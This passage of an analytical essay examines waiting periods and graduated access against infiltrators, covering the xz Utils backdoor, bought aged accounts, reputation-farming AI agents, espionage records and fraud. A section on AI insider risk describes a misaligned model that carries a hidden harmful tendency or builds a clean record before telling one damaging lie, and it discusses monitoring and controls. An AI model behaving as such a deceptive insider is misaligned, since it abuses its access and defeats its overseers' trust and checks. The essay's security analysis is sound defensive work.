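Lourdes's deception ended through a confession rather than detection. In November 2023 Beeblebrox, who had announced the Eostrix block two years earlier, asked the Arbitration Committee to examine claims that Lourdes had pressured less powerful editors over their votes in an election for administrator. The request did not concern sockpuppets, but about a day later Lourdes announced that they were Wifione and blocked their own account. They said they had planted a false real-world identity to mislead people who became curious, Beeblebrox in particular.

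RoySmith argued in 2025 that a stolen administrator account is unlikely to do lasting harm, because other editors soon notice blatant abuse and can easily undo it. That is a large part of why Wikipedia has survived these cases, but it would help little at an organisation whose secrets had already been taken. The argument also applies only to blatant abuse. Lourdes drew a formal complaint by bullying people in a public discussion, and a more even-tempered impostor with the same record might still be an administrator.

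## The xz Utils backdoor: two years of honest work before an attack

In October 2021 a programmer using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements to xz Utils, a free program for compressing files. By March 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions, and in February 2024 they published one containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let them run commands on other people's computers. Wikipedia's long-serving impostors mostly did harm that other editors could undo, whereas Jia Tan could have reached machines whose owners had never heard of xz Utils. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

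### A small library beneath remote logins

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, which are ready-made versions of the Linux operating system. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted only around ten active people on the project's chat channel.

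Administrators usually log in to Linux servers through OpenSSH, which doesn't use xz's code itself. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops a computer's services. Systemd's library loaded xz's library, so code hidden in xz could run inside OpenSSH and replace the function that checks a user's key. Whoever held the backdoor's secret key could have run any command without logging in.

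An organisation that reserves its longest waiting periods for sensitive roles would have had to recognise that this role was sensitive. That was hard to see from inside a file-compression project, because the danger came from how other people had chosen to connect their software.

### How Jia Tan's access widened

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from public records. Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. At this stage Collin read each change Jia Tan proposed and decided whether to accept it. He accepted the first in February 2022 and had accepted four by late April. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judge that Jia Tan did this reasonably well even when it was complicated. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

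Jia Tan then began to receive formal permissions, joining the project's organisation on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in October 2022. By 30 December they could add code without anyone's approval, and on 18 March 2023 they published their first release, though Przymus and Durieux date that release to December 2022. The project had no rule for the timing of these steps, and Collin decided on each one based on the useful work Jia Tan had done.

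Jia Tan gained other kinds of control by taking on chores. In March 2023 they had Google's automated bug-finding service send them its reports on xz. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a service they controlled. This must have looked to Collin like welcome help with administration. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations. Such work attracts little scrutiny, and software can partly automate it, as AI agents that contribute code to gain standing now do.

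For almost 14 months after gaining the right to add code directly, Jia Tan did nothing malicious with it that anyone has found. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious contributions by Jia Tan, all from 2024. Graduated access gave no warning because Jia Tan passed every stage by doing honest work.

The attack began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added the backdoor's main code to the project, disguised as test files, and it continued the next day with the release of version 5.6.0. The instructions that activated the hidden code were only in the downloadable release archive, not in the public source repository. Such archives often contain extra files, so the difference wasn't suspicious in itself. The attack depended on the right to publish releases, which Jia Tan had held for 11 months.

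Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed that remote logins on his test system were using too much processing power. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to xz, privately warned the distributions on 28 March and told the public the next day. Few people had installed the backdoored versions by then, and most who had were running pre-release systems.

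### Pressure on a tired volunteer

In spring 2022, when Collin was still approving every change, strangers began complaining on the project's mailing list. An account called Jigar Kumar protested in April that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long. In May, another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer.

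Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it, but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Collin said he had been thinking about this for a long time, but that a successor would need "the skills, time, and enough long-term interest". Only Jia Tan offered to help; Mensching (2024), in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, points out that nobody who complained did.

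The complainers were probably false personas run by whoever ran Jia Tan. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the encryption keys for the accounts using Proton Mail were created on the day of their first posts or a few days before, although users can also generate new keys for old accounts. Kaspersky's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on the security company's Securelist site, finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens.

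Securelist doesn't rule out another explanation, in which Jia Tan earned the role honestly and a small team manipulated the maintainer into the attack in early 2024. The malicious changes arrived at unusual hours for that account, which fits this explanation, and the complaints of 2022 might have been a coincidence. This seems less likely, given how little trace any of these people left elsewhere, but if it is true, a waiting period at the start would have had no attacker to filter out.

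It is also unclear how much the pressure achieved. Cox thinks it worked, but Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan before anyone on the list had demanded a new maintainer, and he granted direct access about six months after the last complaint. Perhaps the emails mainly made him feel that he couldn't go on alone, at a time when one capable person was offering to share the work. If so, this took very little effort, since Kumar and Ens sent about eight short messages between them, while Jia Tan had to do real work for years.

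Collin was easy to pressure because granting access would reduce his own workload. A manager with an overdue project and one promising newcomer has a similar incentive, though in a company more people usually help decide who gets access.

### What a one-, two- or three-year rule would have done

Suppose xz had allowed people to publish releases only after a fixed time on the project, counted from their first patch.

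| Rule | When Jia Tan could first publish | Compared with version 5.6.0 | Extra time before Collin could hand over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 29 October 2022 | 16 months before | None |
| Two years | 29 October 2023 | 4 months before | 7 months |
| Three years | 29 October 2024 | 8 months after | 19 months |

A one-year rule would have changed nothing, because Collin waited longer than that anyway. A two-year rule would have delayed Jia Tan's first release but still let them publish 5.6.0 on the day they did. Even if the two years had been counted only from when Collin accepted their first patch, the wait would have ended 17 days before the attack.

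Jia Tan had been able to publish for 11 months before abusing the right, so a rule that delayed this right for most of that time would have done little to hinder them. They may have needed some of the time to prepare. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on, but Collin accepted it, so Jia Tan didn't need special rights for that step. Przymus and Durieux note that the attack came shortly before new releases of Red Hat's Linux and Debian. As in Axelrod's model of surprise, the attacker may simply have been waiting for a good moment.

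A three-year rule would have prevented the attack on the date it happened, and might have ruined the plan entirely. On 29 February 2024, as part of an effort to reduce dependencies, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz's library, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. As distributions adopted it, the backdoor's route into OpenSSH would have closed, probably before or soon after the rule allowed Jia Tan to publish anything. A longer wait leaves more time for an unrelated change to spoil a plan, even when nobody suspects the person waiting.

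That is still a weak basis for a three-year rule. The attacker could have looked for another route or chosen a project with a shorter wait, and the Jia Tan account had already written more than 500 patches for several projects. The outcome would also depend on how the wait was measured. A three-year wait counted from the account's creation on 26 January 2021 would have ended four weeks before the release of 5.6.0.

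The rule would also have been hard on Collin. He would have had to publish every release himself until late 2024, even though he had already told people that he couldn't keep up. An honest volunteer in Jia Tan's place might have lost interest, and users would have waited longer for fixes. Collin would most likely have made an exception, since he was the only person the rule restrained and the only one who could change it.

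Other people may have been willing to help maintain xz Utils, but they did not come forward until the attack caused worldwide alarm. A long-term contributor then became the second maintainer, and the number of people active on the project's GitHub pages rose from 19 to 322.

Even a short waiting period could have helped Collin when Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't add code directly, because Collin could have pointed to a date instead of defending his pace and his health. This works best when someone else sets the rule, such as a foundation that supports many projects.

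A narrower control would have been to have a second person build each release from the public source code. The activating instructions would then not have reached users by the route Jia Tan chose. Arch Linux, another distribution, switched to building xz from the public source on the day Freund raised the alarm. A second reader can still miss things. According to the records, Collin committed a change in which a tiny typing error disabled one of xz's security features, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked it. Review of changes to training code has the same limit.

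### Similar approaches to other projects

Two weeks after Freund's warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a cruder attempt. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. Whoever wrote them demanded urgent but unspecified security fixes and asked to be made a maintainer, despite little earlier involvement. The foundation gave none of the senders access, and it spotted a similar pattern in two projects hosted elsewhere. A waiting period of a few months would have been enough to keep these people out, because they hadn't done the work that Jia Tan had.

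Ginn and Arasaratnam advise projects to have a second developer review even a maintainer's changes, to limit who can publish, and to check periodically whether anyone has actually met the people with access. They also warn about false urgency and endorsements from unknown accounts. They concede that general security practices won't stop a persistent manipulator.

Such a person is still hard to detect from their work. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tried to automate the search for behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects. Przymus and Durieux suggest tracking how a contributor's expertise and involvement change, but admit that an enthusiastic, honest newcomer can look much the same as an attacker.

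Jia Tan's long record also made the damage harder to assess. Richard Jones of Red Hat said that everything Jia Tan had contributed, going back two years or more, was now suspect (quoted by James, 2024, on a Fedora mailing list). Collin had to re-examine it all. He published clean versions on 29 May 2024, two months after the discovery (*xz backdoor*, written as Larhzu).

### Delaying releases instead of people

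A project's users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. Any malicious code already exists during this wait, so somebody can find it. insanitybit (2025) observes in *On dependency cooldowns* that attackers may wait weeks or months after gaining access before they exploit it, but are usually caught within hours or days once they do. The xz backdoor followed a similar pattern, since it was public for 33 days after Jia Tan had behaved well for 28 months.

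Debian already delays releases in stages. New versions first enter its "unstable" edition, move to "testing" after two to ten days, and reach the stable edition through a separate process. Version 5.6.0 entered unstable on 26 February and testing on 5 March, so the short delay did not stop it, but it never reached users of the stable edition. A user who waited seven days after publication would have installed the backdoor on 2 March, and one who waited 21 days would have done so on 16 March. Avoiding it would have required a wait of nearly five weeks.

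Most attacks on open-source packages are discovered faster. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, cites William Woodruff's examination of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. Attackers often steal a maintainer's account and have to act before the owner notices. This happened to Axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026, and Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* concludes that even a one-day delay would have stopped the malicious versions from spreading.

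Release delays have since become common in package managers, which programmers use to install other people's code. Several JavaScript tools added them between September 2025 and February 2026, and the main Python and Ruby tools did so around the same time or later. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages automatically, introduced an optional delay in July 2025 and later made three days the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted the delay within ten months, before it became the default. About 64% of the general delays they set were seven days long, which would have been too short to protect against the xz backdoor.

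Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who use these delays are counting on others to install the bad version first. Freund found the backdoor because he was running the compromised version, so if everybody had waited five weeks, the backdoor might have reached them all on the same day.

Paterson proposes that the central package sites hold back every new release while automated scanners and volunteer testers examine it. The sites would also notify a project's maintainers of each release, which should expose many releases made from stolen accounts. Notification would not have helped with xz, because Collin had authorised Jia Tan to publish. Volunteer testers might have noticed the slow logins, as Freund did.

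Attackers can adapt to this kind of delay too. ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes Datadog's warning that "patient attackers may delay malware execution to survive the waiting period". The xz backdoor worked in a similar way, since it would have given access only to someone with the right key. But dormant code, unlike a patient person's intentions, can still be inspected.

Release delays also need exceptions, because users sometimes need a security fix at once. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait. If a person grants the exceptions, an attacker can pressure that person, as happened at Debian in March 2024. The Hans Jansen account asked Debian to take version 5.6.1, which still contained the backdoor, and other new accounts wrote in support, saying it would fix an annoying bug. When a Debian contributor objected to their approach, one of them asked, "can this just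 be fixed?" Debian accepted the new version on 27 March, the day before Freund's warning.

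## Old accounts for sale and AI agents that build a track record

Whoever ran the Jia Tan account worked for more than two years to earn trust, but on many websites an adversary can buy an account that is already trusted. The account keeps its age, history and permissions after the sale, so the buyer can pass a time gate on the first day. Passing the gate then costs the adversary no more than the going price of an account that has already passed it.

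### What a month of age costs

Good current prices exist only for new accounts. Many sites text a code to anyone who registers, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of a number that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of these vendors' prices for more than 500 sites. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of 10 cents for X or Instagram and 11 cents for LinkedIn. Prices varied more by country, averaging 8 cents in Russia, 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the data cover only the price and stock of verifications, so they can't show how much each month of age adds to an account's price.

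The most useful figures on the age of accounts for sale are more than ten years old. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) describes buying about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. The merchants had held the accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, so about half would already have satisfied a 30-day waiting period.

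Suppose a site adopts such a rule and an adversary wants 100 accounts that meet it. One merchant, buyaccs.com, sold accounts less than a day old for $1–3 per hundred. Another, spamvilla.com, charged $4 per hundred for accounts with a median age of 323 days. Buying the older accounts would add $1–3 to the price of the batch. An adversary who can plan a month ahead could instead buy new accounts and leave them unused. Twitter eventually suspended about 5% of the dormant accounts that came from merchants with their own websites, so buying 106 should leave 100. The six spares would cost 6–18 cents.

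The table compares these sums with what other requirements added to prices at the time.

| Requirement | Added cost of 100 accounts |
|---|---|
| 30 days of age, by buying new accounts and waiting | $0.06–0.18 |
| Nearly a year of age, bought ready-made | $1–3 |
| A confirmed email address (Twitter) | About $1.70 |
| A verified phone number (Facebook) | $35–140 |

The extra price for already-aged accounts comes from comparing two merchants whose accounts may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of age. Thomas and colleagues also couldn't test the Facebook accounts, and some of those offers may have been scams. But even if the true premium for age were ten times as high, a 30-day rule would add no more than 30 cents per account.

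Old accounts are cheap because a dormant account costs almost nothing to keep. An old account meets the age requirement and is also less likely to be caught. Thomas and colleagues explain that sites disable new accounts on weak signs of misbehaviour but require much stronger evidence before disabling an old one, to avoid punishing honest users. Managers create the same advantage when they give long-serving colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

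Looking at where the accounts came from worked much better. Thomas and colleagues found patterns in how the merchants named and registered accounts, and Twitter used them to disable 95% of the merchants' accounts, including many not yet used for spam. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were suspended on arrival.

### Buying a reputation

Sellers now offer much more than age. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts on 11 public marketplaces, with median asking prices of $17 for X and $298 for Instagram. Much of what buyers pay is probably for followers. *How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) counted more than 2,000 TikTok accounts for sale in one WhatsApp group, at prices from 95 cents to $235. Their main attraction was that they could supposedly already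 earn money through TikTok's shop or its payments to creators, so buyers were paying for permissions. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists one shop that advertises "aged" accounts and another that sells verified ones for $2.10 to $40 each. None of these prices shows how much buyers pay for age alone.

An account often keeps its reputation after it is sold. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) followed YouTube channels listed on Fameswap, a marketplace where the average disclosed sale price was $731. During the study, 1,024 channels took on a new identity. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers switched from entertaining facts to political news. On average, the channels that changed kept gaining subscribers, which suggests that most of their audience didn't notice or didn't mind.

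About 85% of the listed channels still existed after 200 days, whether or not they had changed identity. In the model of the waiting adversary, that corresponds to a detection rate of at most about 2.4% a month, since some owners may have deleted their own channels. The owners had openly advertised these channels for sale, probably in breach of YouTube's rules, so an impostor who avoids public marketplaces should be harder to find.

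An adversary who hijacks an account gets the same history without paying the owner. Cuevas and colleagues note that hijackers have moved from taking over many small accounts to a few influential ones. But the owner may notice within hours, so a hijacked account suits a quick attack better than a patient one.

Programmers can buy reputations too. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a black market in the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like. Earlier research identified almost 64,000 suspected black-market accounts on the site between 2015 and 2019. Some developers reportedly fake their profiles to impress employers, who may treat a bought record as evidence of experience.

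### AI agents that earn their standing

In early 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, was contributing code to well-known open-source projects under the name Kai Gritun. An article on longform.social reports that human reviewers accepted its work, which was not malicious. The security company Socket called this "reputation farming", meaning activity designed to make an account look trustworthy, but acknowledged that the projects had received real improvements.

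Kai Gritun advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a platform for running personal AI agents, and wanting customers is enough to explain its behaviour. Jia Tan's first two years would have looked similar, but so would those of many ambitious freelancers. The public record shows an agent gaining standing but contains no evidence that anyone meant to abuse that standing.

Other agents have been plainly hostile. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes malicious contributions to the open-source projects of Datadog, a software company whose staff and outside contributors propose nearly 10,000 changes a week. So attackers do use agents, and Kai Gritun's case shows that agents can pass review. In neither case did an agent build up trust and then betray it, as Jia Tan did.

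Projects have mostly responded to the volume of contributions. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026) says that developers merged about 25 million pull requests, or proposed changes, in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. A person still takes about as long to review one. Requiring useful work before granting access therefore demands little effort from an automated newcomer, while volunteers spend their free time checking the work.

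One response is to require a sponsor, as in the system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes. Newcomers can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and each project decides what they must do to earn that. Contributors can also "denounce" someone to block them. This should stop large numbers of strangers, but a patient adversary only has to impress one contributor, as Eostrix impressed two respected administrators on Wikipedia. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that such restrictions can burden first-time contributors acting in good faith the most.

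GitHub limits how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and GitHub plans to let them do so automatically, for example when an account is old enough or has already had a change accepted. An exemption based on age would be a new time gate, which anyone could pass by buying an old account. An exemption based on one accepted change would admit agents like Kai Gritun. The harm would be small in either case, because the exemption only lets someone propose more changes. The harm would be greater if maintainers came to treat the exemption as a sign of trustworthiness.

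The developer Schmalbach explains that anyone who submits AI-assisted work to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, must test it, understand it and answer reviewers' comments personally. This takes time for every persona someone runs, at least while reviewers can tell when a person is answering.

### Running ten personas instead of one

Automation matters most to someone who wants several chances. Running ten personas like Jia Tan would once have taken a team. If software does most of the work, each additional persona takes some computing and a little of its owner's attention.

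At the earlier detection rate of 5% a month, one persona has a 29% chance of getting through a 24-month gate undetected. With ten personas, each detected independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 97%. Doubling the gate to 48 months lowers that chance only to 59%.

The result depends heavily on each persona being detected independently. If finding one persona exposed all ten, the chance of getting any through the 24-month gate would be less than one in 200,000, far lower than for a single persona run alone. Real groups fall between these two cases, because investigators can often link some of the accounts, as they did on Wikipedia and Twitter. An organisation that faces automated personas would therefore probably gain more from looking for connections between newcomers than from making them all wait longer.

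### Length of service for an AI system

Organisations also give AI systems access to their own files and networks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum mostly by staff of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, reports that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks. Most rules on insider risk still define an insider as a person.

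Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, apply the distinction between infiltrators and turned insiders to AI systems. An AI system may have a harmful tendency before an organisation deploys it, or acquire one later through new data, altered instructions or tampering. A tenure requirement helps against human infiltrators, but it may not help against AI systems that are harmful from the start, because it requires the system to stay the same throughout the waiting period, and an AI system may change.

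Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for a month. Together they have more than 80 years of service, but this is not the same as a clean record from 1,000 different employees, because any hidden flaw in the model is in every copy. What the company learns from one copy is also evidence about all of them, at least when they do similar work under similar instructions.

If the waiting period restarts whenever a developer replaces a model with a new version under the same name, a model that changes every few months will never complete a one-year wait. If it doesn't restart, the new version inherits trust that its predecessor earned, much as the buyer of a YouTube channel inherits its subscribers. Martin and Mercer warn that risks may develop if an upgraded system gets less scrutiny than the original did. They also expect AI systems to accumulate access over time, as employees do. A company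 that restarts the evaluation after an upgrade should therefore also reconsider the old permissions.

Waiting also has no obvious deterrent effect on an AI system. The system has no salary to give up or career to postpone, so the monthly cost and discount factor in the simple model have no clear meaning. The amount of evidence the organisation gathers is what matters, and it can gather a lot quickly because, as Martin and Mercer point out, automated tests are fast and don't tire the system. If a system completes 3,000 independent tasks without causing harm, its evaluators can be 95% confident that it does harm in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks *of the same kind*.

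An AI agent's record on routine tasks is much weaker evidence of how it will behave on a rare task with higher stakes. Martin and Mercer fear that a system with a long history of accurate answers could get away with one very damaging lie, because people would have stopped checking. Sobel's theory of credibility describes the same danger.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where an organisation will use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if both fail. They argue that an organisation should keep validating a model's reliability for as long as it uses the model, not only at purchase. This resembles continuous vetting, and it seems a better basis for access than length of service.

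They go too far, though, in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Unlike an employee, a model can be copied overnight, replaced by a successor that keeps the same credentials, or run through thousands of trials in a few days.

### From accounts to employees

Much of the account trade depends on websites having little information about their users, but employers normally check identity documents, criminal records and work history before hiring. The price difference between Japan and Russia suggests that identity rules and expensive SIM cards can raise the cost of a persona far more than a 30-day wait can. Someone who must come to an office can't easily hold ten jobs there under ten names. Some people do get remote jobs under false identities, so the calculation about multiple personas applies partly to remote staff. It applies more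 directly to outsiders who contribute to open-source software that an AI developer uses.

The nearest equivalent of buying an old account is recruiting a current employee, who has already passed the identity checks and completed the waiting period. In the earlier invented example, a sponsor spent $20,000 a month to keep an infiltrator in place, or $480,000 over a two-year wait. Recruiting an employee with access would be much quicker, and it would be cheaper if that person agreed to copy the model weights for less than $480,000.

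Recruiting an employee would be riskier than buying an account, because the employee can refuse, report the approach or have second thoughts. But successful recruitment may leave fewer signs. Cuevas and colleagues found that sold YouTube channels typically changed their name, title and description within about 36 hours, a pattern that YouTube could watch for. A recruited employee keeps the same name and job, so an employer may have to look for unexplained money or unusual contacts.

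A longer tenure requirement leaves fewer employees with sensitive access, so someone trying to recruit an insider may struggle to find a willing one. The requirement may also make those employees easier to identify, since many people publish their job titles and start dates online.

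## Length of service in the records of spies and fraudsters

A tenure requirement does more against infiltrators than against turned insiders, so its value depends on how common each group is and how long turned insiders usually serve before they turn. No good figures exist for AI developers. The nearest substitutes are records of American spies and of people who defrauded their employers.

### 209 Americans

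The US Department of Defense set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center in 1986, after learning that the Navy radioman John Walker had been spying for 20 years. The centre has kept a database of American spies ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to study 209 citizens involved in espionage or closely related offences.

The data come mainly from press reports, biographies and published case histories. Most of the 209 people were convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. The database also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a conviction, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, provided there was clear evidence of actual or attempted spying. People charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power are included if they had tried to pass it information. Herbig sorts them all into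 three periods by when they began, not when they were arrested.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Recruited by someone else | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Held no security clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

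Since 1990, then, 59% have volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the other 27, and friends or relatives recruited the remaining 11.

The decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, is less encouraging than it looks. Many of those who began in the 1980s were young servicemen who never managed to pass any information. Among people who did, the share who lasted five years or more barely changed between the first two periods, from 40% to 42%, then fell to 25%. That last figure may be too low, because someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and others who began after 1990 may still be undiscovered. In 2013, the United States unsealed its indictment of Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer whom Cuba had recruited 30 years earlier.

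None of these figures measures how long people had worked at an organisation before they began spying. The length of a spying career does not include that time, and age is only a rough guide to it. Benjamin Bishop, for example, was 59 when he met the Chinese graduate student to whom he later gave secrets. He had recently retired from the Army and become a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii, so he was a newcomer unless his Army career counts towards his tenure.

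The government has better information on spies' length of service than it has published. A Department of Defense notice lists "years of federal service" among the fields in a database of espionage offenders, but Herbig's tables don't break the cases down that way.

Military rank is a partial substitute for length of service, since it tends to rise with years served. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, studied an earlier version of the same database, with 117 spies. Investigators stopped 10 of the 13 spies in the lowest enlisted ranks at their first attempt, compared with 13 of the 30 in the middle ranks and none of the 11 senior sergeants, chief petty officers and warrant officers. Wood and Wiskoff concluded that the greater risk came from people who had held positions of trust for some years. The numbers are small. The junior spies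 were also often impulsive volunteers, so inexperience may explain their failure just as well as short service does.

### Recruited before they had access

Cuba has repeatedly recruited people first and waited for them to find useful jobs. Its intelligence service recruited Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. The next year she befriended a part-time student there, Ana Montes, and recruited her too. In March 1985 the two women travelled to Cuba through Madrid and Prague on false passports. Their training covered coded radio messages and included practice polygraph tests, so that they could pass real ones later.

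Montes became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the US military's main intelligence service. According to Herbig, she reported to Cuba for 17 years before the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Velazquez worked for a series of government agencies from 1989, six years after her recruitment.

Kendall Myers also taught at the Johns Hopkins school. He and his wife Gwendolyn began working for Cuba in 1978, according to Herbig. A Cuban official told him to look for a job in Washington that would give him access to secrets, perhaps at the CIA or the State Department. In 1985 he moved from contract teaching to a State Department post with a security clearance, which later rose to Top Secret. He memorised material or took notes at work, and Gwendolyn, who never had a clearance, wrote them up at home. He retired in 2007, after the FBI had begun looking for a spy in the department.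 The FBI arrested the couple in 2009.

Montes and Myers are the kind of infiltrators a waiting period is supposed to stop, and their cases show how little a sponsor like Cuba would mind the delay. Cuba had already waited about seven years for Myers to get a clearance. If both employers had withheld secrets from new staff for two years, Montes would still have had about 15 years to spy and Myers about 20. Both would have been doing ordinary paid work during the extra wait, so it would have cost Cuba almost nothing.

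Connections between the three might have exposed them sooner than their conduct at work. All three had links to the same school in the early 1980s, and Cuba gave Montes and the Myerses the same model of shortwave radio. But the FBI learned about Velazquez only when it questioned Montes in 2002. A state that wanted someone inside an AI developer could copy the method by approaching graduate students in machine learning before they applied for jobs there. The three Cuban cases show that this can work, but not how likely it is.

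In 1985, Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union. He did not have any yet, because the Air Force was still processing his clearance. Air Force investigators posing as buyers learned that he meant to start spying as soon as he received it, and a court-martial sentenced him to 30 months.

In Buchanan's case, the delay worked as a waiting period should, but this was because he contacted a foreign government. That step is risky for any spy, and only volunteers have to take it. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, investigators stopped 44% of volunteers before they could pass anything, but only one of the 26 people whom foreign intelligence services had recruited. An insider with a sponsor can therefore be both more patient than someone like Buchanan and harder to catch.

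### How many meant harm when they joined

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to counting infiltrators. It examined 83 people who took documents, data or other resources from the Department of Defense without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Only nine, or 11%, had chosen a career or job intending to steal resources, and there was no evidence of this for the other 74.

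The 11% could be too high or too low. One example given for this category is refusing a promotion to keep access to secrets, which someone who joined in good faith might also do. But a lack of evidence in public sources doesn't prove that someone joined honestly, and if infiltrators were half as likely to be caught as other insiders, the true share would be about 20%. Still, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, also found that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy.

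For most of these insiders, something changed after they joined. Jaros and colleagues found that a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision to steal in 20 of the 83 cases. Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of their 150 spies had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they tried to spy. Such events can happen at any point in a career, even long after a waiting period has ended.

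The risk from insiders continues when they leave a job. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, 26 of the 117 spies continued spying after leaving their employer or began only then. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer unhappy with his retirement terms in 1989, took home classified papers about Navy programmes and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Others sold what they could remember. A former AI engineer can remember a good deal about how a developer trains its models, though not the model weights themselves.

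Spies are recruited more often than most other insiders. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) summarises a Carnegie Mellon University collection of about 1,100 American insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse of computer systems. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of them, whereas 41% of recent spies were recruited. An AI developer probably faces more ordinary thieves than recruited spies, but the spies are probably more dangerous.

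### Experience and limited access

The Marine Corps had been sending inexperienced guards to US embassies in the Eastern Bloc. After a 1986 scandal involving Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the embassy in Moscow, it introduced a form of graduated access. Wood and Wiskoff report that the new policy limited sensitive posts to Marines who had completed a tour at another embassy.

The Marine rule could help even if it never exposed an infiltrator. A young guard on a first posting abroad may be lonely and easy to manipulate, and one who has already spent a tour under embassy security rules is more likely to recognise an approach. A waiting period can therefore make honest people harder to recruit as well as filter out dishonest ones. I would expect it to help new engineers in the same way if they have never worked anywhere that a foreign government wanted to steal from. However, Wood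 and Wiskoff give no figures on whether the Marine rule worked.

Graduated access also seems to limit what an insider can take. Jaros and colleagues knew both the person's highest clearance and the highest classification of what that person took in 23 of their 83 cases. None of those 23 people had taken anything above their own level. Some of the most serious thefts may be missing from this group, because governments reveal least about them. But the finding suggests that each level of access keeps out the people below it, which is useful as long as few people have access to the top level.

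### Tenure and the size of a fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Respondents said how long the main offender had worked for the organisation when the fraud occurred.

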